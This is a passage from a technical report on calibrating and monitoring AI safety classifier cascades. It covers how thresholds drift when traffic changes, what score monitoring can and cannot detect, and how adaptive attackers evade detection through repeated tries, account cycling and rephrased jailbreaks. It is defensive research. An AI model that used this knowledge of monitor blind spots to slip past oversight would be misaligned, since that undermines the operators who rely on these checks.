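Smaller differences in the data can also make a threshold unreliable. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions written for training, and then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on which language model it was reading. At the second-stage cost in the worked example, a classifier meant to escalate 5% of messages would cost 2 units per message. If it escalated 23.6%, the detector's rate for Llama-2, it would cost 5.7. In one of Gao's experiments, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%.

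Resetting the threshold on real traffic brings the false positive rate back to its target, but the detector may still miss many harmful inputs. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) separates two problems in probes that score images together with text. If all scores have moved up or down, a new threshold is enough. If harmful inputs no longer score above harmless ones, no threshold will help, and the probe needs training on the new kind of data. In the paper's experiments, a probe moved from one test collection to another flagged up to 79.5% of harmless inputs instead of 5%, and no new threshold brought its recall close to that of a probe trained on the second collection.

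Thresholds set on one dataset do sometimes work on another. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, moved certified thresholds between datasets in 20 combinations. The error rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of them and reached 15.5% in the other. Error rates on the original datasets had been well below the limit, which left room for them to rise. However, a wider margin means more unnecessary checks, and *CARE* still recommends recalibrating for each new setting.

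### A change in the traffic mix

Cost and false positives can change even if both classifiers work exactly as before. Suppose chemistry and medical questions make up 4% of a service's harmless traffic, and a new school term raises the share to 8%. The rates below are invented.

| | Other questions | Chemistry and medical questions | All traffic before | All traffic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 4% | 40% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
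| Wrongly flagged | 0.02% | 2% | 0.10% | 0.18% |

Compute per message rises about 14%, from 2.09 to 2.38 units, and the false positive rate nearly doubles. An operator who records rates for each type of traffic can predict both changes without new labels by reweighting those rates to match the new mix.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured how such a correction affects precision and the share of requests answered, using requests to a virtual assistant. The system answers the requests it is confident about and declines the rest. When the share of requests outside its subject rose to 30%, its precision fell to 75%. Reweighting brought precision back to 94%, but the system then answered only 46% of requests.

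Reweighting can't help if the meaning of the inputs changes, for example if a harmless phrase becomes a code word. The inputs look the same, so only new labels can reveal the change. In the same experiments, when such a change affected 5% of cases, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 91% but roughly halved the share of requests answered. When it affected 10%, no threshold passed the test.

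### Monitoring and recalibration

An operator can watch the escalation rate, the flag rate and the distribution of scores without labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the latest 100 scores with a reference sample, using a test based on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The test detected 87% of the artificial shifts, after an average of 40 steps. False alarms became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic like that of a real service, unless Leong first recalibrated the monitor on such traffic.

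Score monitors detect changes in ordinary traffic much better than changes in rare attacks. In the worked example, a million messages contain 100 harmful ones, and the best AND cascade flags 58 of them along with about 1,000 harmless messages. If every attacker switched to a phrasing that the first stage scores like ordinary traffic, the cascade would catch only 12. The operator would probably not notice, because total flags would drop from about 1,058 to 1,012, and random variation alone typically moves the total by about 33.

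Checking a random sample of cleared messages would catch few of the harmful ones that the first stage misses. If the operator sent 1 in 100 cleared messages to the second stage, that stage's workload would rise by about 5%. With the original attacks, the first stage misses 15 harmful messages per million, so the sample would include only about one of them for every seven million messages. The sample would still give the operator second-stage scores for ordinary messages that the first stage clears, which a joint search needs. Labelling samples to find errors is also slow. In *Available Guardrails*, a monitor that checked 2,000 cases detected a change affecting 2.5% of them only 11% of the time.

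Regular recalibration limits how long a threshold can stay wrong, but each new certificate could also be wrong. If each has 95% confidence, the probability that at least one of twelve independent monthly thresholds breaks its limit is up to 46%. To keep the probability for the whole year to at most 5%, the operator can allow each month one-twelfth of that 5%, which raises the minimum sample for a 0.1% limit from 2,995 harmless messages a month to 5,478.

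### Attackers who adapt

Attackers respond to the classifier, unlike other causes of changing traffic such as a school term. They look for inputs that the cascade misses and keep using them, so average recall on old attacks overstates the protection. Suppose a test set contains ten equally common types of attack, and the cascade catches 95% of nine types and 5% of the tenth. Its average recall is 86%, but it will catch only 5% of the attacks from someone who discovers the tenth type and keeps using it.

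For this reason, Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall separately for each type of attack, at the threshold the operator would use. In their tests, some detectors ranked a type of attack well overall, with a high AUROC, but caught little of it at a low false positive rate. Changing a detector's reference examples to improve recall on one type of attack could lower recall on others.

New attacks can be much harder to catch than known ones. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of attacks that used published jailbreaks, but 42% of those that Gemini had newly rewritten as stories. They say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

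In an AND cascade, no later stage can correct a miss by the first. An operator who tests the second stage only on attacks that reached it will overestimate how many attacks the system catches, because that sample leaves out the attacks the first stage missed.

Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. If a cascade catches 95% of attempts and attempts succeed independently, 14 different tries give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success. With randomized thresholds, resubmitting the same message can be enough. If a system uses a lenient pair of thresholds for a random 10% of messages, a request that passes only under the lenient pair has an 88% chance of getting through within 20 tries. The operator can remove the benefit of resubmitting by choosing the pair once for each account, but an attacker can still get another chance by opening a new account.

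### Red-teaming the whole cascade

People who attack the complete system can measure its resistance better than a stored collection of attacks can, because they react to refusals, concentrate on the weakest stage, and try again when something nearly works. Their attempts also show how much effort a successful attack takes, which describes the protection better than the share of old attacks caught. Anthropic's bounty programme and the UK AI Security Institute's tests, described earlier, both worked this way.

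The small sample also limits these results. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours. If successes occur at a constant rate, that rate could be as high as one per 366 hours, at 95% confidence. Testers who are more skilled or know more about the system might succeed even more often.

Red-teaming is too slow and expensive for comparing thousands of threshold pairs, but an operator can choose the thresholds using stored scores and then have testers attack the chosen setting. If the operator later lowers a threshold in an AND cascade, every message flagged before is still flagged. The cascade therefore lets through no new attacks, and the old test result can only overstate how often attacks succeed. Raising a threshold can let through attacks that failed in testing, so the operator should at least replay the stored attempts and preferably run a new round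 of testing.
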